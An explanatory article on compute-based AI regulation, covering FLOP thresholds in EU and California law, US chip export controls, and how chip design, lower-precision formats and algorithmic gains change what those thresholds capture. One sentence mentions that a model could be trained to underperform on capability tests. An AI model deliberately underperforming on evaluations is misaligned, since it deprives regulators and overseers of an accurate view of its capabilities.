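# How efficiency gains beyond chip fabrication affect compute-based AI regulation

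## What compute rules measure and what effective compute is made of

Compute-based AI regulation is law whose scope depends on an amount of computation. In its two main forms, the European Union and California impose duties on developers of AI models that took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train, and the United States restricts the export of chips that calculate faster than a set rate. Both approaches arose because the most capable AI models since about 2010 have mostly been those built with the most computation, so an operation count roughly indicates which models deserve attention.

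The computation a developer can use depends partly on chip manufacturers, which keep fitting more transistors onto a piece of silicon. But a lot of the progress comes from designers who get more speed out of an unchanged manufacturing process, engineers who keep chips busier during training, and researchers who find methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Some of these gains make a given number of operations cheaper to run, while others let developers train a better model with the same number. These are different problems for a rule with a fixed operation threshold, and fixing one can make the other worse.

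### Operations, speed and training runs

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. People often confuse the two, partly because many writers use "FLOPs" for both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take about 530,000 A100s running for a week.

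A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In a training run, a cluster of chips feeds the model data in small pieces called tokens (for text, a token is a word or part of one) and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict ordinary text. Post-training includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

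There is a handy estimate of what all this costs in operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. By this formula, a model with 400 billion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 42 trillion tokens. The EU has a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) associates that threshold with models of about one billion parameters, and a model of that size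 reaches it after some 17 trillion tokens.

The estimate is rough, but the error matters little when the regulatory thresholds are a factor of ten apart. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of AI training, puts the coefficient between 5 and 8 and uses 6 as its baseline. Two refinements matter more. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the calculation should count only those active parameters. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each answer, another for a reference copy of the model to assess it, and then the usual training compute, for a total of about 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6.

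### What the factory contributes

Chipmakers build processors by lithography. They project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat this for many layers. Each generation of this manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as 7 nm or 4 nm. A finer node fits more transistors into the same area, and each transistor needs less power. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. For decades, this growth in transistor counts was the main reason that computation got cheaper.

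A chip factory, or fab, affects AI training through the node it can manufacture, which limits how much a designer can fit on one chip, and through its output in wafers per month, which limits how many chips there are. Neither is a measure of how well the chips work together once installed, or of how a developer uses the operations they perform.

### The identity

One line puts all of this together:

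effective compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time × algorithmic gain

The first four factors multiply to give training compute, the actual number of operations. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses this product to estimate the compute of models whose developers report only their hardware and training time. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves, and the paper assumes 30% when it has no better figure. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of how long training takes on university hardware, notes that a calculation from the manufacturer's specifications alone assumes 100% utilisation, which is unrealistic because chips normally lose time to limits on memory bandwidth and to the structure of the model.

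The fifth factor, algorithmic gain, is how many times more operations an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. If a new method needs 10^25 FLOP to match the performance an older one reached with 10^26, the gain is 10 and the effective compute is still 10^26 FLOP.

| Gain | Factor it moves | What it needs from fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Finer process node | Peak speed per chip | New lithography and a new process |
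| Higher factory output | Number of chips | More wafers |
| Better chip design at the same node | Peak speed per chip | Nothing beyond existing production lines |
| Lower-precision number formats | Peak speed per chip | No finer node, but circuits built for the format |
| Packaging, memory and links between chips | Mostly utilisation; peak speed where several dies count as one chip | Packaging and memory plants, rather than finer lithography |
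| Better training software | Utilisation | Nothing |
| Better algorithms | Algorithmic gain | Nothing |

The number of chips depends directly on fab capacity, and their peak speed depends on it in part. How long the chips run depends on how long the developer is willing to wait and how much it can spend.

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation, for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations in each of those seconds, so about 3.1 × 10^21 over the whole run. Divide 10^26 by that and the answer is roughly 32,000 chips. Changing one assumption at a time, while asking for a model of the same quality, gives this:

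| Change | Chips needed | Operations counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 10^26 |
| Peak speed doubles | 16,000 | 10^26 |
| Utilisation falls to 30% | 43,000 | 10^26 |
| Run lasts 180 days | 16,000 | 10^26 |
| Algorithmic gain of 10 | 3,200 | 10^25 |

Only the last row, a better algorithm, changes the operation count, cutting it to a tenth for the same model. Hardware changes affect how many chips the developer needs, and therefore the price, but a run of 10^26 operations still takes 10^26 operations.

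The cost also depends on these assumptions. The run above costs about $125 million at $1.80 per chip-hour for an Nvidia H100, a price that Heim and Koessler assume and call optimistic. They estimate $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, which at the same hourly price implies that each chip delivers about 7 × 10^14 operations per second, compared with 4 × 10^14 in the example. Neither cost estimate includes staff or earlier experiments.

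The algorithmic gain in the identity has no single value, because it depends on the baseline and the test of performance, and researchers have not agreed on either. It can also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one change of model design is worth a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. A gain measured in small experiments may therefore be a poor guide to the gain in the runs that regulators care about. The identity also covers only training. Developers can use additional computation when the model is answering questions, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of compute thresholds, found no regime that attaches an obligation to that use.

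### Two families of rule

Training-compute thresholds apply to models or to the companies that develop them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise, and this classification brings duties such as testing and incident reporting. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the first working example of such a threshold, used the same figure, but President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. These rules measure the product of the first four factors in the identity and leave out the fifth.

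Chip export controls apply before training begins. The US rules grade a chip by its total processing performance (speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles) and its performance density (the same figure divided by the chip's area), and restrict sales of high-scoring chips to certain countries, above all China. This limits the number of chips a buyer can get and the peak speed of each, but not utilisation, training time or algorithmic gains. A developer with half the chips can reach the same total compute by training for twice as long, if it can accept the delay.

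### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators care about harm, which compute measures only indirectly. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, argue that more training compute goes with lower loss (fewer errors in prediction), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Loss fell smoothly, with no sign of the jump. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and recommend it only as a first filter to decide which models get a closer look.

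The case for compute is mostly practical. An operation count is a single number that means the same thing on different hardware. Developers also know it before training starts, because large runs cost so much that they have to plan them, and they can calculate the total as 6 × parameters × tokens. This gives them time to tighten security around the run itself. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. They are also easier to game, since a developer can choose flattering tests or train a model to underperform on tests where a high score would be unwelcome.

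Outsiders can also check the figure. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so a provider could confirm roughly how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or its data. European Commission (2025) guidance for model providers describes two independent ways to estimate the total, one from hardware and running time and the other from the model's architecture and training data. A large mismatch between the two estimates would be a reason to ask questions.

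This is possible but so far rarely done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing regimes rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical means of verifying them. There is also no settled definition of which compute to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also leaned towards counting by default everything that contributes directly to a deployed model's parameters. The growth of reinforcement learning makes the pretraining-only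 definition harder to defend than it was in 2024.

Regulators can also control access to chips. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists this excludability and a concentrated supply chain among the reasons that compute became a tool for policy. A handful of manufacturers make the processors, and a government can stop a shipment of them much more easily than it can keep a training method from people who have read about it.

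### Two ways a fixed number can fail

Suppose a legislature writes 10^26 FLOP into a law and leaves it there.

Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $125 million run would cost about $31 million after a little over four years, and many more developers could afford it. A 10^26 FLOP model is no more dangerous when it costs less to train, but by then the leading developers may be training with far more compute, and the law's duties would fall on companies well behind them. The rule would then be over-inclusive, covering weak models that its drafters were not worried about. The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time the article appeared.

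Better algorithms also cause under-inclusion, where strong models stay below the compute threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification that the figure includes post-training, so broadening the definition of training compute to include it would not bring these models above the threshold. One reply to the post pointed out that the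 very largest models could still be above it, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

Heim and Koessler had anticipated the problem but expected it to arrive gradually. They also argued that compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it gets a worse model. That argument depends heavily on the architecture and training algorithm staying the same. They describe better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion, which is fair to the developers, but the distinction makes little difference to a regulator because the model is below the threshold either way.

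The two failures are easy to confuse, and the AI Act's text may conflate them. It directs the Commission to update the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", as if these were two versions of one trend. Heim and Koessler suspect a misunderstanding. Cheaper hardware lets more developers reach 10^25 FLOP, which is, if anything, a reason to raise the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same 10^25 FLOP can then produce a more capable model.

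Whether a model counts as weak also depends on the rule's purpose. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP using 2026 methods may be far behind that year's leaders and still stronger than any model that existed when the EU chose its threshold. Covering it wastes effort if the rule is meant to monitor the frontier, but it belongs in scope if the rule is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger. Erben and colleagues favor monitoring the frontier and suggest using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as algorithms improve.

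A regulator who wants to target a fixed level of capability has to keep lowering the compute threshold, which can extend the rule to more companies. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. Under the worked example's assumptions, a 10^25 FLOP training run takes about 3,200 chips and costs $12.5 million. Many companies that are nowhere near the frontier can afford that, and more will be able to each year.

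## Chip design gains at a fixed manufacturing process

Training runs get cheaper partly because chips get faster. The source of that speed matters to regulators because a government can block the sale of the lithography machines that finer transistors need, but a company cut off from new process nodes can still improve its designs on old ones. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, attributes a factor of only 2.5 in a thousandfold gain to manufacturing. Design and number formats would then account for nearly all of the gain, but the 2.5 figure depends on a debatable measure. When Nvidia last had to design a new flagship on nearly the same process as the old one, it got most of the extra speed at a given number format by using twice as much silicon.

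### Getting more arithmetic out of the same silicon

Most AI models train on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which contain thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Before a GPU can carry out an instruction, it has to fetch it, decode it and collect the numbers involved. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a keynote by Nvidia's chief scientist, put the energy used by this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on an old 45 nm process. That is about 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by the multiplication and addition that a basic instruction performs.

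The remedy is to make each instruction do more arithmetic. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, so a designer knows in advance what arithmetic is coming. In 2017 Nvidia's Volta generation added dedicated matrix-multiply units, which the company sells as tensor cores. One instruction takes two 4×4 grids of 16-bit numbers, multiplies them and adds the result to a third grid, for 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Dally's figures give the energy per operation:

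| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Overhead | Total per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four-element dot product | 8 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| 4×4 matrix multiply | 128 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

The 14-fold energy saving comes entirely from spreading the same 30 picojoules of overhead over more operations, and the arithmetic itself uses as much energy as before. Because power and cooling limit how much a chip can do at once, using less energy per operation lets it do more operations per second. Nvidia does not seem to have inflated the overhead, since slides from Stanford give 20 to 40 picojoules of control energy per instruction, though both sets of slides draw on the work of the same engineer, Mark Horowitz.

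Most of this gain can happen only once. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) put the overhead in current GPUs at 11%. A design with no overhead would be about 12% faster.

Structured sparsity saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Many values in a trained model matter little, and a developer can set them to zero. Since its Ampere generation of 2020, Nvidia's hardware has supported one fixed pattern, in which at least two of every four consecutive values are zero. The chip multiplies only the other two, which doubles its nominal speed. But the developer must first make the model fit this pattern, and the benefit goes mainly to inference, meaning the use of a finished model. For Rubin, its newest generation, Nvidia lists tensor-core training speeds without sparsity and includes it only in inference speeds. One of the two methods in the European Commission's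 guidance estimates training compute from hardware and running time, and using an H100's sparse speed in that calculation would wrongly double the estimate.

The cruder option is a bigger chip. A lithography machine can expose only about 858 mm² at a time, according to the research institute Epoch AI, and Nvidia's largest dies (the individual pieces of silicon) have been close to that limit since Volta, whose die measured 815 mm². For Blackwell, its 2024 generation, Nvidia put two full-size dies in one package and made them appear to software as a single GPU.

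### Trends at a fixed number format

A chip calculates faster when its numbers have fewer bits, so a fair comparison of chip designs uses the same number format for each. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, and FP16 and BF16 both use 16.

Epoch's 2023 study covered 47 accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips) common in machine-learning experiments since 2010, alongside 1,948 other GPUs. Based on the peak speeds in manufacturers' datasheets, speed at 32-bit precision (FP32) doubled every 2.3 years (uncertainty range 2.1 to 2.6), which is about a 20-fold gain in ten years. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found the same pace at 16-bit precision, a gain of 36% a year. That analysis used a larger Epoch dataset, which now holds more than 180 accelerators by Epoch AI's count.

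Tensor cores added a further speedup to this trend. On the same chip, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores was about eight times as fast as ordinary FP32 on average, and about 15 times as fast on the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship. Epoch also estimates the speedup at roughly tenfold, but calls this very speculative because it has data from so few chips. The speedup comes from both a shorter number format and a specialised unit, and the datasheets do not separate their effects.

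The 2023 study also allows a rough estimate of how much manufacturing contributed. Transistor counts doubled every 2.9 years, which is 11-fold growth in a decade. Die sizes barely grew, so nearly all the extra transistors came from finer nodes. If speed had followed the transistor count, it would have grown 11-fold instead of 20-fold, which leaves a factor of about 1.9 for design and faster clocks together. Given the uncertainty in the transistor trend alone, that factor could range from about 1.3 to 2.5. Finer manufacturing therefore probably accounts for most of the growth in ordinary FP32 speed.

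A newer study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), found much faster growth. Among Nvidia's datacentre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, speed doubled every 1.43 years at FP16 and every 1.67 years at FP32, or about 127-fold and 63-fold over ten years. Growth is faster mainly because the study includes tensor-core speeds in the trend, while Epoch treats them separately. The study also excludes less popular chips, which Del Sozzo and colleagues think other studies weight too heavily.

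The 1.43-year doubling time describes the past better, since developers did move their training onto tensor cores. It is riskier as a forecast, because part of it reflects Nvidia's one-time introduction of this new kind of unit.

Energy efficiency has also improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies that the efficiency of leading chips doubles every two years. The 2023 study found a doubling every three years, but it measured performance at FP32, which excludes the tensor cores.

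The cost of crossing a legal threshold depends more on price than on any of these. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance bought by an average dollar of AI-chip spending has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, faster than the 2.1 years that Heim and Koessler cited. If rental prices fell at the same pace, the $125 million run would cost about $23 million after a little over four years, compared with $31 million at the slower rate. The gains have been uneven, with performance per dollar nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

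### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally gives a more dramatic account, which starts with the K20X, a 2012 chip that ran at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with Nvidia's newest chip at the time. In slides for an earlier ACM talk, the gain was 317-fold in eight years. The 2023 keynote extended the comparison to the H100, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended it to the B200, the first Blackwell flagship. The 2026 talk kept the 2024 factors.

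| Source of the gain | To the H100, ten years | To the B200, twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2 |
| Stated total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

*Heeding Huang's Law*, a post by Merritt on Nvidia's blog, presents the thousandfold gain as a successor to Moore's law and names it after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law mixes number formats, since Nvidia can't keep shortening its numbers forever. They calculate that the mixing makes progress look nearly twice as fast as their own estimate.

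They have a point. These are peak inference speeds. The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers, while the H100 figure of about 4,000 trillion is for 8-bit numbers with sparsity switched on. But the total is real on its own terms, and it is possible to reconcile it with Epoch's trend by going from one chip to the other a step at a time:

| Step | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
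| K20X, ordinary FP32 | 3.94 | – |
| H100, ordinary FP32 | about 66 | 17 |
| H100, 16 bits on tensor cores | 990 | 15 |
| H100, 8 bits on tensor cores | 1,980 | 2 |
| H100, 8 bits with sparsity | about 4,000 | 2 |

Only the 17-fold step is comparable to Epoch's fixed-format trend, which predicts a gain of about 20-fold over a decade. The two sources are consistent because Epoch measured how fast one kind of arithmetic improved, and Dally multiplied that by the gain from every change in the kind of arithmetic. A developer who trained in FP32 on a K20X and later in BF16 on an H100 gained about 250-fold in peak speed, a quarter of the headline figure.

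Dally's factor for the manufacturing process is harder to accept as it stands. In the 2026 talk, he said he used performance per watt to estimate manufacturing's contribution. He added that the metal pitch, the spacing of a chip's wires, shrank by a factor of slightly less than 3 between 28 nm and 4 nm, so one should expect a gain of only 3.

Pitch is a length, however, so wires that sit three times closer in both directions allow up to nine times as many transistors in the same area, close to the 11-fold growth that Epoch measured over ten years. Designers built the tensor cores out of those transistors. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, of which manufacturing supplied 1.3 by Dally's measure or about 3.5 by transistor count. Even the higher figure leaves nearly two-thirds of the growth to design and number formats, so his broad conclusion holds. But his 2.5x figure is a poor guide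 to what a designer would lose without access to new nodes.

The factors are also somewhat inconsistent. The 2024 slides give a 5,000-fold gain in speed and a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, so the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. Without the second die, which increases speed and power together, the factors multiply to 2,400, about twice the efficiency gain on the same slides. They are round numbers that reproduce a total, and none should be relied on to within a factor of two.

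### The H100 and the B200

A cleaner test is to compare two chips made with nearly the same process. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H100 on its 4N process and the B200 on a close relative, 4NP. The figures below come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* and from *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, a conference presentation by Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024). Speeds are for 16-bit numbers on tensor cores, without sparsity.

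| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 990 | 2,250 | 2.27 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 814 | over 1,600 | about 2 |
| Transistors (billion) | 80 | 208 | 2.6 |
| Rated power (watts) | 700 | 1,000 | 1.43 |
| Speed per mm² | 1.22 | at most 1.41 | at most 1.16 |
| Speed per watt | 1.41 | 2.25 | 1.59 |
| Speed per billion transistors | 12.4 | 10.8 | 0.87 |

Doubling the silicon accounts for a factor of 2 in Blackwell's 2.27-fold speedup over the H100. Nvidia says only that the total area is more than 1,600 mm², but two dies can't exceed twice the lithography limit, or 1,716 mm², so speed per square millimetre rose by between 8% and 16%. Some of that gain may come from manufacturing, because each Blackwell die holds about 30% more transistors than an H100 in roughly the same area. Under the US export rules, a change like this roughly doubles a chip's total processing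 performance but barely changes its performance density.

Nvidia's presentation makes the design gain look larger. Tirumala and Wong report that Blackwell does twice as much 16-bit work per clock cycle in each streaming multiprocessor, a block of arithmetic units repeated across the GPU. But the whole chip is only 2.27 times as fast, so the number of blocks and the clock speed together rose by only about 14%. Nvidia mostly used the doubled silicon to make the blocks bigger rather than adding more of them.

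The headline gain is larger still because it includes a change of number format. Dally's figures rise fivefold, from 4,000 trillion operations per second on the H100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The second die accounts for a factor of 2 and the switch to 4-bit numbers for another factor of 2, which leaves a factor of 1.25 from other changes.

The B200 did better on efficiency, with 59% more speed per rated watt than the previous generation, but Epoch's trend of 40% a year would have given 96% over the two years between them. Rated power is a specification for the cooling system, so it can differ from what a chip draws in use.

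Independent measurements show smaller gains for Blackwell than its specifications suggest. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared a B200 with an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The B200 trained an image-recognition model 1.85 times as fast and a small, 1.3-billion-parameter language model 1.55 times as fast. Its energy efficiency was 32% better. Both speedups are smaller than the increase in silicon area, so the B200 did less work per square millimetre than the H200 on these tasks. Models this small may not use the chip's full capacity, and Blackwell's software was still immature, so large training runs could well come closer to the specifications.

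Design changes can produce large performance gains at a fixed manufacturing process. In Dally's chart, 16-bit performance rises from 21 trillion operations per second on the P100 (2016) to 125 trillion on the V100 (2017), and Dally places both chips in the 16 nm generation. The V100 had a larger die, but most of the sixfold increase came from tensor cores.

The H100 was made on a newer process than the 2020 A100 (TSMC's 4N rather than 7 nm), but design still mattered a great deal. Speed at 16 bits rose 3.2-fold with about 1.5 times as many transistors on a die of almost the same size, so speed per transistor more than doubled. Some of that came from raising the power limit from 400 to 700 watts. Design gains seem to come in irregular jumps, when engineers find and remove a large inefficiency. Overhead was the largest inefficiency so far, and at 11% there is little of it left to remove.

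### Rubin

Rubin is no help as a same-process comparison, because TSMC makes it on a newer process, N3P, as Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* notes. It does show what Nvidia now does with additional transistors. NVIDIA's engineers describe a chip with 336 billion of them, 1.6 times as many as the B200, on two compute dies that are again as large as lithography allows. Without sparsity, the speeds compare as follows:

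| Format | B200 (trillion operations per second) | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 4,000 | 1.8 |
| 8-bit floating point | 4,500 | 17,500 | 3.9 |
| 4-bit floating point | 9,000 | 35,000 | 3.9 |

At 16 bits, speed rose only slightly more than the transistor count, and speed per watt may not have risen at all. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* reports early guidance of about 1,800 watts per GPU, which would make Rubin's 16-bit efficiency equal to the B200's despite the finer node. In 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, each transistor delivers about 2.4 times as much computation as before. Nvidia achieved part of this gain by cutting back 8-bit integer arithmetic, which AI developers no longer want. Tom's Hardware lists Rubin at 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, down from 4,500 trillion for the B200.

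Early results for whole systems are closer to the low-precision figures. Ibarra et al. (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that engineering samples of a 72-GPU Rubin rack ran a DeepSeek model with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the equivalent Blackwell rack. That gain reflects faster memory and better links between the chips as well as faster arithmetic. For training, Nvidia projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train the same large model in the same time. This fourfold reduction is close to the ratio at 8 or 4 bits and more than twice the ratio at 16 bits.

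Until Blackwell, halving the number of bits roughly doubled a tensor core's speed, so the trend at one format was a fair guide to the others. On Rubin, going from 16 bits to 8 more than quadruples it. Rubin will look like an ordinary generation in Epoch's 16-bit trend, even though a developer who can train at 8 bits gets a chip nearly four times as fast as the previous generation.

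## Lower-precision number formats

Only developers who can train in 8 bits or fewer get Rubin's nearly fourfold gain over Blackwell. Shorter numbers take less silicon to multiply but are less exact, and too much rounding error can ruin a training run. Even so, developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, and some to 8, and in 2026 Nvidia trained a 550-billion-parameter model largely in 4-bit arithmetic. Training-compute thresholds count a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one, so using a shorter format doesn't change a model's legal status. But it reduces the number of chips a run needs and makes chip counts a less reliable measure of how many operations a developer has used.

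### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number is written in binary scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits set a power of two, which determines how large or small a number the format can represent, and the mantissa bits hold the significant digits. The standard 32-bit format, FP32, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits (Patel, 2024, *Neural Network Quantization & Number Formats From First Principles*).

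To multiply two of these numbers, a circuit adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas. The addition takes little work, but multiplying the mantissas works like long multiplication on paper. Each digit of one is multiplied by each digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. Each mantissa has an implied leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so FP32's 23 stored bits become 24, and the circuit has to compute 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products.

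| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | One-bit products | B200 tensor-core speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 576 | – |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 121 | 2,250 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 64 | 2,250 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 16 | 4,500 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 9 | 4,500 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9,000 |

Going from BF16 to FP4 cuts the work of multiplying mantissas 16-fold but makes the B200 only four times as fast. One reason is that the chip still has to add up thousands of products, and it does this in a longer format because a small product would otherwise be lost to rounding when added to a large running total. Patel notes that in short floating-point formats, multiplying takes few resources and adding up the products takes many. The chip also has to move all these numbers, and that work falls only in proportion to their length.

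FP16 and BF16 are both 16 bits long but divide those bits differently. BF16, which Google introduced, gives up precision to match the range of FP32. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels et al., 2024) describes a similar trade-off at 8 bits. The forward pass needs more precision, which favours E4M3. The backward pass produces gradients, the calculated adjustments to each parameter, which vary so much in size that the extra range from E5M2's additional exponent bit is more useful than extra precision.

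### Sharing a scale factor

FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Many values in a model are thousandths or smaller and would round to zero. Block scaling addresses this by giving each small group of neighbouring values a shared scale factor.

Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.03. Dividing every value in the block by 0.005 brings the largest to 6, the top of the FP4 range. A value of 0.011 becomes 2.2 and rounds to 2, which converts back to 0.010 when multiplied by 0.005. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. One unusually large value can therefore cause others in its block to round to zero, so smaller blocks are more accurate.

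Nvidia's Blackwell chips support two versions. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, compares them. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 values and allows only powers of two as scale factors. In the example, MXFP4 would have to divide by 1/128, or about 0.0078, because dividing by the next smaller power of two, 1/256, would push the largest value past 6. The largest value then becomes 3.84, and the top of the range goes unused. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses blocks of 16 and an 8-bit floating-point scale factor that can be much closer to 0.005. It adds a second, 32-bit scale factor for the whole grid of numbers. Including block scale factors, MXFP4 takes about 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 about 4.5.

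NVFP4's extra quarter of a bit reduces training loss considerably. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each of MXFP4, NVFP4 and BF16. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 and 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

### Training in 4 bits

In the report's main experiment, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and finished just over 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did better on grade-school mathematics (92.3% against 89.1%) and worse on coding (56.7% against 59.5%), a difference that Nvidia suspects is noise.

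Two techniques helped control the rounding errors. If many small gradients round the same way, the errors add up, so Nvidia rounds each gradient up or down at random, with closer values proportionally more likely. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 four times in five and 3 one time in five, so the average stays 2.2. Nvidia also applies a Hadamard transform, a reversible mixing step that spreads an outlier over its neighbours before rounding. The loss got worse when Nvidia removed either technique.

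Nvidia has since used 4-bit training for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active on each token, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training the Ultra model took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combines the best parts of several published methods and tests the result on two smaller models.

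| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Extra loss in NVFP4 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters (2025) | 7 × 10^23 | Slightly over 1.5% | A full FP8 run |
| 8 billion (2026) | 5 × 10^22 | Under 1.2% | A full BF16 run |
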